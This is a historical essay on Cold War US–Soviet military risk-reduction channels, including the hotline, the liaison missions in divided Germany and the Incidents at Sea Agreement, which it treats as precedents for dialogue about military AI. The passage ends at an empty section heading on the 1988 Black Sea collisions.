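# Cold War US–Soviet military risk-reduction channels as precedents for AI dialogue

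## Why two hostile militaries needed ways to talk

Military risk-reduction channels are standing arrangements through which the armed forces of rival states warn, question and reassure each other in peacetime. The United States and the Soviet Union built several of them between 1946 and 1991, while their forces prepared to fight each other. Some placed officers inside territory the other side held, some set rules for warships that met at sea, and others carried messages in a fixed format between offices in Washington and Moscow. The channels were meant to reduce the risk that an accident or a misread signal would start a war neither government wanted, and they did not limit either side's weapons.

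Inadvertent escalation is movement towards war that neither side intended, caused by accident, error or misreading. For example, NATO might hold a large exercise, and Soviet commanders might raise their alert level as a precaution. If NATO officers cannot tell whether the Soviets are taking a precaution or preparing to attack, they may raise their own alert level. Both sides would then be closer to war, even though each had acted defensively.

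The doubt that starts such a chain is often reasonable, because an exercise can hide an attack. Miles points out in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, a 2020 article on the crises of 1983, that Moscow itself used exercises of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, as cover for moving troops into Czechoslovakia in 1968. Soviet commanders in the 1980s had also lived through the German surprise attack of 1941. Yurii Andropov, the Soviet leader, told a former American ambassador in June 1983 that war might not come about through evil but "could happen through miscalculation".

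A confidence-building measure is an agreed practice, such as a notification or a visit, that makes military activity easier for a rival to interpret without limiting the weapons themselves. Under arms control, states agree to give up certain weapons or uses of them. *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), follows the scholar Marie-France Desjardins in sorting confidence-building measures into four kinds: sharing information, admitting inspectors and observers, setting "rules of the road" for military operations, and limiting readiness and operations.

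The term "confidence-building measures" entered diplomacy with the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, according to Puscas's *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the United Nations' disarmament research institute. In the act, 35 states agreed to notify each other of major military activities and to observe them, on a voluntary basis. Washington and Moscow already had such measures in place by then, with a hotline since 1963 and a naval agreement since 1972.

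Such measures usually depend on a channel, a standing arrangement that lets named offices or people on two sides reach each other under agreed procedures. Many of the messages sent through a channel are notifications, which report a defined event in an agreed format. One side sends a notification because an agreement calls for it, whether or not anyone is worried.

Channels can serve crisis prevention or crisis management, which are easily confused. Crisis prevention is routine communication that keeps an event from becoming a crisis. For example, a government that plans to test a missile in the other's direction announces the launch beforehand so that the missile does not cause alarm when it appears on radar. Crisis management is bargaining between governments during a crisis. During the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, Washington used the hotline to avoid a misunderstanding about American fleet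 movements in the Mediterranean.

### Two early agreements and their gaps

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 showed both governments how much they needed a fast, direct link. On 20 June 1963 their negotiators in Geneva signed the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963), which set up the hotline. It carried text between teleprinters over a cable circuit through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup. Each side wrote in its own language. Facsimile machines, which let the leaders send maps and charts, were added only after the *Agreement to Expand the U.S.-USSR Direct Communications Link* (1984). Kennedy (1963) called the hotline "a limited but practical step". Each government had to deliver incoming messages to its head of government, and an American working paper of December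 1962 had argued for keeping the link for emergencies, such as a military crisis moving too fast for ordinary diplomacy. The hotline was therefore no use to a captain with a Soviet destroyer across his bow or a staff officer puzzled by an exercise. Both governments had proposed broader measures in 1961 and 1962, including exchanges of military missions and advance notice of large troop movements, but the memorandum included neither of these.

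The second agreement, which officials usually call the Accidents Measures Agreement, grew out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks and took effect on 30 September 1971. The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971) gives the full text. Each side promised to guard its nuclear weapons against accidental or unauthorised use. Each also promised to notify the other at once of an unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation, or of unidentified objects on its missile-warning systems, if the event could create a risk of nuclear war. Both had to give advance notice of planned missile launches that would go beyond their own territory and towards the other side. They were to send urgent messages over the hotline but could send less urgent ones by any means, since the agreement set up no office to handle them. The larger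 gap was that the agreement covered nuclear accidents and missiles but not colliding warships, stray aircraft or troops on exercise, which is where the two armed forces actually met.

### The autumn of 1983

US–Soviet relations had been worsening since the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. In March 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for missile defences. NATO was also preparing to station new American nuclear missiles in Western Europe from the end of that year. The commander of Soviet missile defence described those missiles as a "cocked pistol to Moscow's temple".

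On 1 September a Soviet interceptor shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, which had strayed into prohibited Soviet airspace on its way from New York to Seoul. All 269 people on board died. Later that month Vladimir Kryuchkov, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence, told his East German counterpart that the Soviet authorities had been certain the aircraft was on a reconnaissance mission and would not have fired on a passenger plane. Kryuchkov had reason to defend the Soviet action, but he was speaking privately to an ally. Neither the hotline nor the 1971 agreement gave an air-defence commander a way to ask American officers about an unknown aircraft. The Politburo, the Soviet ruling committee, held an emergency meeting the day after the shootdown, and in November it decided that Soviet forces would not shoot down another foreign aircraft that strayed into Soviet airspace. According to Miles,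 Russian memoirs and histories consistently treat the shootdown as the most dangerous moment since the Cuban missile crisis.

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system reported missiles on their way from the United States, five of them according to *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023). The system was a year old and gave at most 25 minutes' warning. The watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the alarm false. In the popular version, which The Conversation's *How the world reached the brink of nuclear war* repeats, Petrov averted a panicked retaliation by keeping the warning from his superiors. According to Miles, however, Petrov dismissed the alarm at once and the General Staff in Moscow immediately accepted his conclusion, which Miles takes as a sign that Soviet officers did not seriously expect an attack. The 1971 agreement covered unidentified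 objects detected by warning systems, but in this case the outcome depended on how a few officers interpreted a faulty sensor.

The third episode was Able Archer 83, a NATO command-post exercise that ran from 7 to 11 November. In this type of exercise, headquarters staff rehearse decisions and messages without troops in the field. In the script, Soviet forces had invaded Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway and then crossed into West Germany with chemical weapons. NATO replied with nuclear strikes on East European cities and, when those failed to stop the advance, with an all-out attack. According to the after-action report quoted in Unredacted's *The Able Archer 83 War Scare* (2013), the second round of simulated strikes came on the morning of 11 November.

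During the exercise, activity increased at Soviet air bases in East Germany and Poland and at some Soviet missile sites. Leonard Perroots, a senior intelligence officer with the US Air Forces in Europe, saw this and was alarmed. He nonetheless used his own judgement and instructed that American forces should not raise their readiness in response, which avoided another round of matching alerts.

### How close Able Archer came to war

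Historians dispute what the Soviet alert meant. The alarming account comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain. He recalled a flash telegram from Moscow, dated 8 or 9 November, and concluded from it that his superiors feared the countdown to a nuclear first strike might have begun. For more than a year after the alert, the CIA's top officials dismissed the Soviet "war scare" as propaganda, according to Slate's *Apocalypse Averted* (2021). Perroots, who was not satisfied, raised the matter again when he retired in 1989, and the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, an independent panel that advises the White House, reopened the files.

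The board reported in 1990 that the United States might have put its relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". The National Security Archive, a research group that fought for twelve years to have the report released, presents it as confirmation that the scare was real (2015). In passages the Archive quotes elsewhere, the board also described the Warsaw Pact's response as "unparalleled in scale" and thought that some Soviet forces were preparing to pre-empt or counterattack a NATO strike. The Archive answers the objection that NATO held such exercises every year by saying that the 1983 version had at least four new components (2013).

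Miles drew a much calmer picture from the archives of the former Warsaw Pact states. East German analysts knew the exercise's script beforehand and noted that it did not reflect NATO's real view of the international situation. Project RYaN, the intelligence programme that supposedly sounded the alarm in Moscow, was still a research effort in 1983, and its list of 292 warning signs was not final until 1986. The Warsaw Pact ended its alert on 9 November, the day the script turned to nuclear use, when a disguised attack would have been most likely. The Politburo discussed only domestic business at its first meeting after the exercise. A review in ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, endorses Miles's argument.

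The board worked from American intelligence records and interviews with American and British officials, which show what Western analysts believed about Soviet fears but are only indirect evidence of the fears themselves. Miles has documents from the other side, but they are mostly East German and Czechoslovak because the KGB's archives remain largely closed. Some of his witnesses are retired Soviet officials who may not have wanted to admit that they had been frightened. Even so, the claim that Soviet leaders considered striking first looks weak, because it rests heavily on Gordievsky's recollection and nobody has produced the telegram. There is agreement that some Soviet forces raised their alert, but the cause is still disputed. Gottemoeller and Zhukov treat it as settled when they write that a misreading of NATO communications triggered the alert.

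The later channels did not depend on whether the Soviets really feared an attack. Reagan wrote in his diary on 18 November 1983 that they were so paranoid about one that "we ought to tell them" nobody intended it. He later wondered whether "maybe they are scared of us", according to the National Security Archive, and wanted to explore the question face to face. Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner had proposed centres for exchanging warnings earlier that year, before the Soviets shot down the Korean airliner. The events of that autumn gave their proposal momentum.

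### The six channels

Two of the six channels that the following sections examine were already running in 1983, and the rest followed within seven years:

- **1946–1990:** the military liaison missions in divided Germany, small teams of officers whom each side allowed to travel in the territory under the other's control.
- **25 May 1972:** the Incidents at Sea Agreement (INCSEA), a set of rules and signals for warships and aircraft that meet on or over the high seas.
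- **15 September 1987:** the agreement on Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers (NRRCs), a pair of message centres in Washington and Moscow.
- **1987–1991:** exchanges between the two countries' military chiefs and defence ministers.
- **12 June 1989:** the Agreement on the Prevention of Dangerous Military Activities (DMA Agreement), for forces of all kinds that operate close to each other. It took effect on 1 January 1990.
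- **1990:** the Vienna seminar on military doctrine, which is a state's official account of what its armed forces are for and how they would fight.

Writers on military AI return to these cases because software adds new ways for forces to act by mistake or be misread. An autonomous system chooses actions without a human directing each one, so it can follow its programming and still do something no commander would have wanted. CNAS warns that a rival who sees the act may be unable to tell whether anyone intended it.

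## The military liaison missions in divided Germany, 1946–1990

The oldest of the six channels grew out of the occupation of Germany. In 1945 British, American, French and Soviet forces divided the country into four zones, and their commanders had to deal with each other to run it. Article 2 of a wartime Allied agreement had provided for this by attaching representatives of the other powers to each commander-in-chief "for liaison duties", according to the text reproduced by CVCE, an archive of documents on European history.

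General Robertson and Marshal Zhukov agreed in principle in February 1946 to exchange military missions between the British and Soviet zones, according to government minutes in the History Commons collection. The resulting Robertson–Malinin Agreement took effect on 16 September 1946 (King's Collections, *Robertson-Malinin agreement*). The Americans and the French followed with their own agreements in spring 1947. Lieutenant General Clarence Huebner and Colonel-General Mikhail Malinin signed the American agreement for their two commands on 5 April 1947 (Stewart, 2022, *Huebner-Malinin Agreement creates Military Liaison Missions*).

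The three agreements that set up the missions were reciprocal and were made between military staffs. The British, American and French missions each had a house in Potsdam, just outside West Berlin, and dealt with the commander of Soviet forces in Germany. In return, the Soviets had a mission in each of the western zones. The one in the American zone was based in Frankfurt.

The agreements set the size of each mission by the number of passes. The British agreement allowed 31 for each side, the French 18 and the American 14. About 50 staff without passes supported the 14 Americans who had them, according to the U.S. Army's *US Military Liaison Mission ends October 3 1990*. Pass holders could travel "without escort or supervision" anywhere in the zone except, in the words of the Huebner–Malinin text, "places of disposition of military units". Both sides also declared restricted areas, some permanent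 and some for the length of an exercise. Mission members had near-diplomatic immunity.

The missions' official task was to handle business between the two commanders-in-chief. The Soviet External Relations Branch issued the missions' passes, looked after their houses in Potsdam and received their messages and complaints.

East Germany, which became a state in 1949, had not signed the agreements that set up the missions. Western crews refused to recognise the authority of its police or army, and when East Germans stopped them, they insisted on waiting for a Soviet officer. Many of the worst incidents began with that refusal.

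### What happened on a tour

Mission members called their journeys "tours". In the 1980s an American tour started with a list of targets from national and regional intelligence agencies, with new or modified Soviet equipment at the top. The crew drove from West Berlin to Potsdam and set out from there in uniform in a marked car. American crews had two men, while British crews had three, usually an officer, a sergeant or corporal, and a driver. According to Forces News, the British crews carried maps, cameras and dictaphones but no weapons, and avoided writing down anything incriminating.

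After leaving Potsdam, a British crew had no contact with its headquarters. It might stay out for several days, cooking its own food and sleeping in the car or in the woods. Officers of the Stasi, the East German secret police, often followed, and the driver's first job was to lose them. The crew then found a place to watch a railway siding, a barracks gate, a radio site or an exercise, and photographed and counted what passed.

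Soviet units put up signs around their installations forbidding the missions to enter. British crews treated any sign not backed by an official notice as a clue to where to look. They also searched rubbish heaps outside Soviet bases for discarded notes, which conscripts short of supplies had often used as toilet paper (Alexander 2026, *BRIXMIS and the Secret Cold War*). Crews handed over their film when they returned to Berlin. The British mission's tours produced more than 300,000 photographic prints in 1984, according to the Military Intelligence Museum.

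Some tours ended in detention, which the Americans called getting "clobbered". *Getting Clobbered*, Thompson's article for the US National Archives, quotes a June 1983 memorandum that put American tours at over 600 a year. Ten to fifteen of them, or about one in fifty, led to a detention or another incident, and the mission considered two or three of those serious. Usually the tour lost a few hours, but Soviet and East German trucks also rammed mission cars fairly often. In March 1979 a car rolled over twice and its tour officer was out of action for four weeks. In 1973 a bullet went through a driver's boot and just missed the foot.

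### How liaison turned into intelligence work

In the late 1940s, as relations worsened, American tours began to look for signs of a surprise attack, according to Stewart, a US Army historian. The British did the same as their fear of an attack on NATO grew. The Soviets responded by restricting more areas, watching the tours more closely and detaining their members more roughly. Eventually the American mission had two sets of orders, and Warford (2016) quotes both in *James Warford on the USMLM and the T-64*. The official orders called for liaison between the two commanders, while the secret orders directed the mission to "exploit its liaison status and attendant access" to collect intelligence in East Germany.

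The missions' spying was an open secret. Dave Butler, a veteran of the British mission, told Forces News, "We were spying. They knew it and we knew they knew it." Alexander writes that all four occupying powers took advantage of how vague the word "liaison" was. A government that expelled the other side's mission for spying would have lost its own, so each side tolerated the other's tours, though it harassed them and withdrew passes from individuals who went too far.

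Liaison continued, and the fullest record of it comes from a dispute that began in early 1962, when East German police used force against an American tour near Gotha. The Americans put a guard around the Soviet mission in Frankfurt, and the Soviets did the same to the American house in Potsdam. On 5 April the two commanders-in-chief, General Bruce Clarke and Marshal Ivan Koniev, met in Potsdam to settle the dispute. The U.S. Army Europe's *Brief of Report of Meetings Between the Commanders in Chief* (1962) is the American account, which Clarke's staff compiled from their notes.

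Clarke complained that his mission had suffered about 60 incidents in two and a half years, against 20 for the Soviet mission, and that someone had shot at his men in five or six of them. He wanted Koniev's personal assurance that this would stop. Koniev answered that he had already expressed regret in a letter, and that this included the assurance. Koniev said the American officer near Gotha had ignored a policeman's order, had not waited for a Soviet officer and had nearly run the policeman over while driving off. He had brought a list of American violations but said he would rather not go through it. The two men agreed that the missions would resume normal work under the 1947 text, and Koniev supported Clarke's request that the American mission report any incident to the External Relations Branch at once.

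Koniev also explained a separate clash with a British car, which had approached the border in the dark while East German police were on alert for an escape attempt. Then, after sending most of the staff out of the room, he asked Clarke not to let American missiles appear in a parade in West Berlin the next month. Clarke said he had no authority to decide that but would inform his government. The dispute over the missions had given the two commanders a reason to meet, eight months after the Berlin Wall went up. Magzter's *Brits Behind the Iron Curtain* describes this kind of contact as the original idea, a way to settle disputes before they turned into a military confrontation.

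Still, meetings at this level were rare. The British mission's official liaison consisted mostly of receptions, parades and wreath-laying, with an occasional formal message.

### Spying or reassurance?

A confidence-building measure requires both sides' agreement. The two sides had agreed that mission members could travel under a pass, but not that they could photograph tanks. Much of what the missions collected would have been most useful in a war. Stewart credits the Americans with first identifying the PT-76 light tank, the SS-21 missile and the T-80 tank, and with producing an annual list of Soviet units in East Germany. A NATO planner could use that list to judge whether an attack was coming or to choose targets.

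Stewart nonetheless argues that the missions "unwittingly" worked as confidence-building measures, because they gave every government some comfort that the others were not preparing for war. There is a good case for this. The Soviet army in East Germany was too large to attack westwards without moving troops, fuel and ammunition by road and rail. Mission crews were on those roads all year, so if they saw nothing unusual, that was evidence that no attack was being prepared. The Soviet command could have closed the roads to them, but a sudden, wide closure would itself have been a warning, so the missions paid close attention to every temporary restriction. Alexander calls the British mission a "tripwire" partly for this reason.

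The missions also saw far more than later formal inspections did. The Stockholm Document of 1986, an agreement among 35 states, allowed small teams to inspect large military exercises on demand. Harahan, in *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, counts five such inspections in the first year, 1987, and the United States conducted only one of them. The American mission alone had been sending out more than 600 tours a year.

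It is harder to show that this observation calmed anyone. The missions toured throughout 1983, yet Western analysts argued for years about what the Soviet alert that November had meant. A crew could report that aircraft were being readied at a base, but not whether the pilots' commanders were frightened or planning something. Ofner's doctoral dissertation, *Uniform Intelligence* (2024), finds that the American mission's reports showed a persistent gap between what the American public feared and what the Soviets were willing and able to do, but that the reports were underused because they were not politically useful.

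The evidence also comes almost entirely from one side. Stewart writes for the US Army's intelligence centre, and most of the other accounts come from Western veterans, museums and archives. Alexander, a CIA officer who writes under a pen name, faults the 2024 history he reviews for making little use of Soviet and East German sources. The Soviet missions could tour West Germany in the same way, but any reassurance this gave Moscow did not prevent Andropov's worries in 1983. There is a reasonable case that tours reassured Western headquarters, but the claim that they also reassured the Soviets remains mostly an assumption.

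### The deaths of Philippe Mariotti and Arthur Nicholson

In 1984 Philippe Mariotti of the French mission died when East German troops rammed his car, but the missions continued. A year later a Soviet soldier killed an American officer, and the dispute reached the US and Soviet governments.

On 24 March 1985 Major Arthur Nicholson and his driver, Sergeant Jessie Schatz, drove to a Soviet tank shed near Ludwigslust, in the north of East Germany. Nicholson got out to take photographs while Schatz kept watch from the car. A Soviet sentry opened fire and killed Nicholson.

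The two governments agreed on little else. Soviet officials said that Nicholson had entered a marked restricted area, and that the sentry had challenged him and fired a warning shot before he tried to escape. American officials said that the shed lay outside any restricted area then in force and that the sentry had given no warning. They also accused Soviet soldiers of keeping Schatz from giving Nicholson first aid.

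Each side could find support in the wording of the 1947 agreement. It closed all "places of disposition of military units" to the missions, and a Soviet officer could easily read that to include a tank shed. In practice, however, the missions treated as off limits the areas that each command had formally declared restricted, and they had ignored signs posted elsewhere for decades without either side ending the arrangement. The parts of the agreement that Stewart quotes also did not specify what a sentry could do to a uniformed foreigner with a valid pass and a camera.

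General Glenn Otis and General Mikhail Zaitsev, the two commanders-in-chief, met in Potsdam on 12 April. Washington announced afterwards that the Soviets had agreed not to use force or weapons against mission members. Moscow disputed that account and refused to give the apology and compensation the Americans wanted. The quarrel spread to other contacts, including that year's naval review talks under INCSEA.

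Despite whatever Zaitsev had promised, Soviet fire injured the driver of another American tour on 17 September 1987. Thompson reports that this time the Soviets apologized outright. The two governments did not commit in writing to settling dangerous incidents without force until the DMA Agreement of 1989.

Neither side closed the missions in 1985, probably because of the same reciprocity that had ended the quarrel of 1962. If the Americans had closed the Soviet mission in Frankfurt, they would have lost their own in Potsdam, which gave them their best view of the largest Soviet force facing NATO, and the Soviets would have lost their legal right to tour the American zone. The agreements also belonged to the military commands, which used them every week, rather than to politicians, who might have wanted to make a gesture. Thompson notes that the Americans discussed their response to each incident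 at length and always wanted to keep tension low while holding the other side responsible. Nicholson was the only tour officer of the American mission to die in its 43 years.

### Closure, and the inspectors who came after

The tours continued after the Berlin Wall fell in November 1989. Soviet troops were still in East Germany, and there were further incidents into 1990. The missions closed on 2 October 1990, the day before German reunification, because the occupation zones that had justified them were about to disappear. Some of the British mission's intelligence work continued covertly for a few years, without passes or immunity, while Soviet forces remained in the country.

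By then at least two American veterans had moved to inspections under the INF Treaty of December 1987, which committed the United States and the Soviet Union to destroying about 2,700 ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. On 1 February 1988 Roland Lajoie, a former chief of the American mission and a fluent Russian speaker, became the first director of the On-Site Inspection Agency, which the Pentagon had just set up to carry out the treaty's inspections and escort Soviet inspectors. Thomas Wyckoff says in *Mission* that he made 165 trips into East Germany between 1982 and 1986. The West Point Center for Oral History's *We're Just Soldiers A Long Way From Home* records that he later worked in Russia as an INF inspector.

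Harahan's account of the agency's first staff also includes former attachés, Russian linguists, treaty negotiators and officers from American missile units, so two careers do not prove that the missions trained a generation of inspectors. Inspection also differed from touring. An INF team of ten flew to a named point of entry, went to a site on an agreed list and had Soviet escorts throughout. Officers who had spent years evading Stasi surveillance now worked alongside Soviet officers, and both team leaders signed the report at the end of an inspection.

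## The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972

At sea, the two militaries had no passes, liaison officers or agreement to govern their encounters. The deadliest early encounters were in the air, where clashes killed more than a hundred Soviet and American aviators during the Truman and Eisenhower years, according to Winkler and Warner's *Incidents at Sea* (2017). The Soviet navy mostly stayed near its own coast until the 1960s, when it began sending warships and intelligence-gathering ships around the world. They met the US Navy wherever they went.

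US and Soviet crews harassed each other at sea. Aircraft flew low over ships, ships bumped, and gunners aimed at vessels they had no orders to attack. A captain who saw a missile launcher swing towards his ship could not be sure it was a drill. Redden and Saunders (2012) argue in *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions* that these encounters were more likely to spread than earlier incidents in the air. An air incident usually involved a few aircraft whose pilots were under constant orders from the ground, but a collision at sea could involve ships from two large fleets, with others close enough to join in.

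After a run of incidents in the Sea of Japan, the United States proposed talks in the spring of 1968, but the Soviet Union did not accept until November 1970. Encounters became less frequent from late 1968 through 1969, then increased again with Okean 70, a 1970 Soviet exercise involving more than 200 vessels. Smith's *Incidents-at-Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* says that two serious collisions between Soviet warships and American destroyers, in April 1970 and October 1971, made the need for action obvious. The second collision cannot explain the Soviet decision to hold talks, because it happened almost a year after the Soviet Union had accepted.

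Redden and Saunders think fear of escalation was probably the main reason. A Soviet interpreter said privately during the talks that naval leaders doubted whether some young commanders had the maturity or ship-handling skill to work so close to the Americans. Soviet intelligence ships were by then following American forces much as American ships followed theirs, so each side could harass the other's crews. The Soviet Union also had a growing merchant fleet that its navy could not protect everywhere.

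Naval staffs negotiated the agreement in two nine-day sessions, in Moscow in October 1971 and in Washington in May 1972. John Warner, then Secretary of the Navy and later one of the two senators behind the risk reduction centres, signed it with Admiral Sergei Gorshkov in Moscow on 25 May. It was one of nearly a dozen agreements from President Nixon's summit there, and the limits on nuclear weapons drew most of the attention.

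### The rules and the signals

INCSEA applies to ships and aircraft beyond the territorial sea, the coastal belt that a state controls. It builds on the international collision regulations, which sailors call the Rules of the Road and which settle which of two ships must give way. The U.S. Navy's *United States/Russian Federation Incidents at Sea and Dangerous Military Activities Agreements* (2008), an instruction to American commanders, notes that these regulations do not fully account for a ship that is following another on purpose. Under INCSEA, a ship on surveillance must stay far enough away to avoid the risk of collision and must not "embarrass" (hamper the movements of) the ship it is watching.

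*Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area* (Raynova, 2016) sets out the other main rules. Ships must not manoeuvre in a way that hinders the other side's formations or get in the way of a ship that is launching or landing aircraft or taking on supplies. A carrier has to hold a steady course while its aircraft take off, so a destroyer cutting across its bow could cause a crash. Both sides also agreed not to manoeuvre through busy shipping lanes where international traffic schemes apply.

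The agreement forbids simulated attacks. Ships may not aim guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's vessels, launch objects towards them or shine searchlights on their bridges. Aircraft commanders must use "the greatest caution and prudence" when they approach, and may not practise attacks on ships, perform aerobatics over them or drop hazardous objects nearby. The rules for aircraft filled a larger gap than those for ships, because no international rules had covered how military aircraft should behave around each other or warships.

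Each side must normally give three to five days' notice of any planned action that could endanger ships or aircraft. It gives this notice through the ordinary radio broadcasts that warn all mariners, so fishing boats receive it as well as the other side's navy.

Commanders also have to signal what they are about to do, using the lights, flags and codes that ships of all countries share. These did not cover everything two rival warships might need to tell each other, so in 1974 the two navies adopted a supplementary table of signals. A ship first sends "YV1" to show that the next signals come from this table, then sends them by flag, flashing light, Morse, semaphore or voice. The navies set aside a few signals for radio communication with aircraft. On the radio, ships call each other "U.S. warship" and "Russian warship", and they may use plain English when safety requires it.

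The two governments have since widened the rules. A protocol of May 1973 banned simulated attacks on the other side's non-military ships, which gave the Soviets some of the protection they wanted for their merchant fleet. The American instruction of 2008 also forbids using lasers in ways that could injure people or damage equipment. Raynova writes that the US–Russian agreement has no laser rule. An exchange of diplomatic notes in 1998 amended the original text, which probably explains the discrepancy.

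### What the negotiators left out

The Soviet delegation wanted fixed minimum distances between ships and aircraft, but the Americans insisted on general rules of conduct instead. Moss, a historian at the US Naval War College, wrote for the U.S. Naval Institute that an agreement was possible only because the Soviets gave way, on the understanding that they could raise the question again. The two sides set up a committee to study whether fixed distances would work in practice, but 45 years later they had still not agreed on any.

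A fixed minimum distance would be easy to check by radar, and a captain would know exactly when an approaching aircraft had broken the rules. Admiral Vladimir Komoyedov, a former commander of Russia's Black Sea Fleet, complained in 2016 that the agreement still did not specify one. The Americans probably objected partly because of surveillance, since in 1972 a crew had to get close to a new Soviet ship to see it well. Moss thinks the case for fixed distances is stronger now that ships and aircraft can watch each other from further away.

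The agreement also excludes submarines unless they are on the surface, although ships must signal when submarines are exercising nearby. Smith says the Americans insisted on having no rules for encounters between submarines. He does not explain why, but a submerged submarine depends on staying hidden, and it cannot follow rules about signals and safe distances without revealing its position.

### How the annual review works

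The 1972 agreement lets the two navies raise complaints between meetings. The US Navy reports collisions and other incidents to the Soviet naval attaché in Washington, and the Soviet navy reports them to the American naval attaché in Moscow. The navies also meet once a year, alternating as host, to review incidents and discuss how the agreement is working.

Vice Admiral John Weinel led the American delegation at the first review, which opened in Washington on 14 May 1973. He told his team not to boast or look for secrets, to accept that the Russians might sometimes be right, and to remember that both sides could see "the foolishness of the games of chicken" (quoted in Winkler, 2016, *Trust Began with a Lie*).

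The airline had lost the Soviet delegation's luggage. When Admiral Vladimir Alekseyev demanded to know where it was, Weinel, his American counterpart, replied that the Americans had not finished searching it. Alekseyev ordered breakfast, and for the rest of the visit he told people what an honest man Weinel was. When Weinel landed in Moscow a year later, the Soviet reception party timed the delivery of his bags, which took about four minutes.

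Handling incidents under the agreement depends on evidence. Under the U.S. Navy instruction, as of 2008, a ship involved in an incident had to immediately send a message giving the signals exchanged and each vessel's position, course and speed. The Chief of Naval Operations could then raise the matter promptly with the Russian attaché. Officers were not to call these exchanges diplomatic protests, which went through State Department channels.

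A detailed report follows within 15 working days, with a chronology, a reconstruction on a chart, and photographs or video. The Navy prefers pictures that include part of the reporting ship in the foreground, to give a sense of distance, and the other ship's wake, to show how it turned. Intelligence close-ups are less useful. To support a complaint about aimed guns, a crew needs video or a series of photographs that shows the weapons moving. American units must also file reports when the Russians accuse them of a violation, and the delegations discuss both sides' allegations at the review.

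The two navies review incidents at an annual meeting without an outside judge, and a review succeeds if the navy at fault changes what its crews do. John Lehman, Secretary of the Navy under Reagan, said in 1983 that when the Americans raised a pattern of Soviet harassment at an annual meeting, "those practices stopped". The Soviets had objected to how American fighters joined up with Soviet bombers near US exercises, and the Americans changed their procedures.

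### Why the reviews survived the early 1980s

The agreement's first serious test was the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979. In April 1980 the American ship *Harlan County* went to observe Soviet anti-submarine exercises in the Barents Sea. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) reports that the Americans counted six Soviet violations between 11 and 18 April and two more incidents by the end of the month. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the review due in Moscow on 12 May. Pentagon officials had already thought about delaying it or moving it to Vienna.

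M. J. Cifrino, a legal adviser, argued against postponing the review because the Soviets might claim that the Americans had breached the agreement and that the two sides would have to renegotiate it. Besides, the review existed to deal with violations, and the Navy now had eight incidents to discuss. The delegation went to Moscow on time but declined the lavish social programme. This annoyed their hosts, who kept pointing out that the Soviet navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

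The entertainment stayed modest for several years. Soviet visitors had toured New York and Newport in 1979, but in 1981 they saw the Smithsonian museums and a home and garden store in Virginia. According to Winkler, the talks of 1981, 1982 and 1983 were nevertheless cordial.

In September 1983, after the shootdown of the Korean airliner, Soviet ships interfered with American and Japanese vessels searching for the wreckage. The Americans protested through the agreement's procedure. Admiral Sylvester Foley, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, recalled telling the Soviets to "cut it out", and said they did. Rear Admiral Ronald Kurth found the Soviet delegation very conciliatory at the 1984 review. The killing of Major Nicholson in March 1985 disrupted that year's review talks, but neither government withdrew from the agreement.

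Many accounts credit the agreement's survival to the navies' handling of it. Smith stresses that naval staffs kept the original negotiations practical and away from political attention. Lehman called it "a good example of functional navy-to-navy process". An officer in a closed room can admit that one of his captains behaved badly much more easily than a foreign minister who has just denounced the other government in public. Keeping complaints separate from diplomatic protests also makes such admissions easier.

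But the Soviet navy had its own reasons to protect the arrangement. Captain Edward Melanson, who served on several American delegations, thought the Americans saw the agreement as technical, while the Soviets also valued it for setting their navy apart from their other services. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, an article opposed to a similar deal with Beijing, notes that the Soviet army had no such relationship with its American counterpart. Politics also affected the meetings. Civilian officials at the Pentagon decided whether the 1980 review would go ahead, and Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger forbade the 1982 delegation to travel overnight outside Moscow. Closed meetings made it easier to settle complaints, but they would have achieved little if either navy had stopped wanting the agreement.

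### What the incident figures can show

Winkler writes that the number of incidents fell substantially during the agreement's first decade. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Lehman said in 1985 that their frequency was "way down from what it was in the 1960s and early 1970s". Neither account gives a yearly count. Winkler's *Incidents at Sea* lists some 250 adversarial encounters, according to a review by Bogart, but a list of known cases does not show how often incidents occurred.

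Even a full set of yearly totals would be hard to interpret. The figures depend on what crews choose to report, and an agreement that asks them to document violations may increase the number of reports even as behaviour improves. Incidents had also dropped in late 1968 and 1969, before the agreement, and then risen again. Redden and Saunders attribute part of that earlier fall to American statements of concern. Détente could also account for some of the later decline. Counts of collisions and close passes also cannot show how many would have led to shooting.

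Yuan Zhang, a historian at Wuhan University, is more sceptical. Drawing on American records of the negotiations, he argues that both governments cared most about reducing incidents in ways that suited their other military aims, and that the agreement changed the form of their confrontation without easing the underlying tension. This is a fair description of the politics, but rival navies can stop aiming guns at each other while they continue to compete. The better evidence that the agreement worked comes from particular cases, such as the changed intercept procedures and the end of the harassment in 1983, in which crews changed their behaviour after a complaint. Most of the testimony about these cases, however, comes from American officers and officials who had worked with the agreement and thought well of it.

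Other governments found the agreement useful enough to copy. Britain signed its own version with Moscow in 1986, and West Germany followed in 1988. SIPRI's *Security at Sea* (1990) included a chapter by the scholar Sean Lynn-Jones on applying and extending the US–Soviet rules. By 2016, Raynova could compare eleven such agreements.

### The Black Sea collisions of 1988

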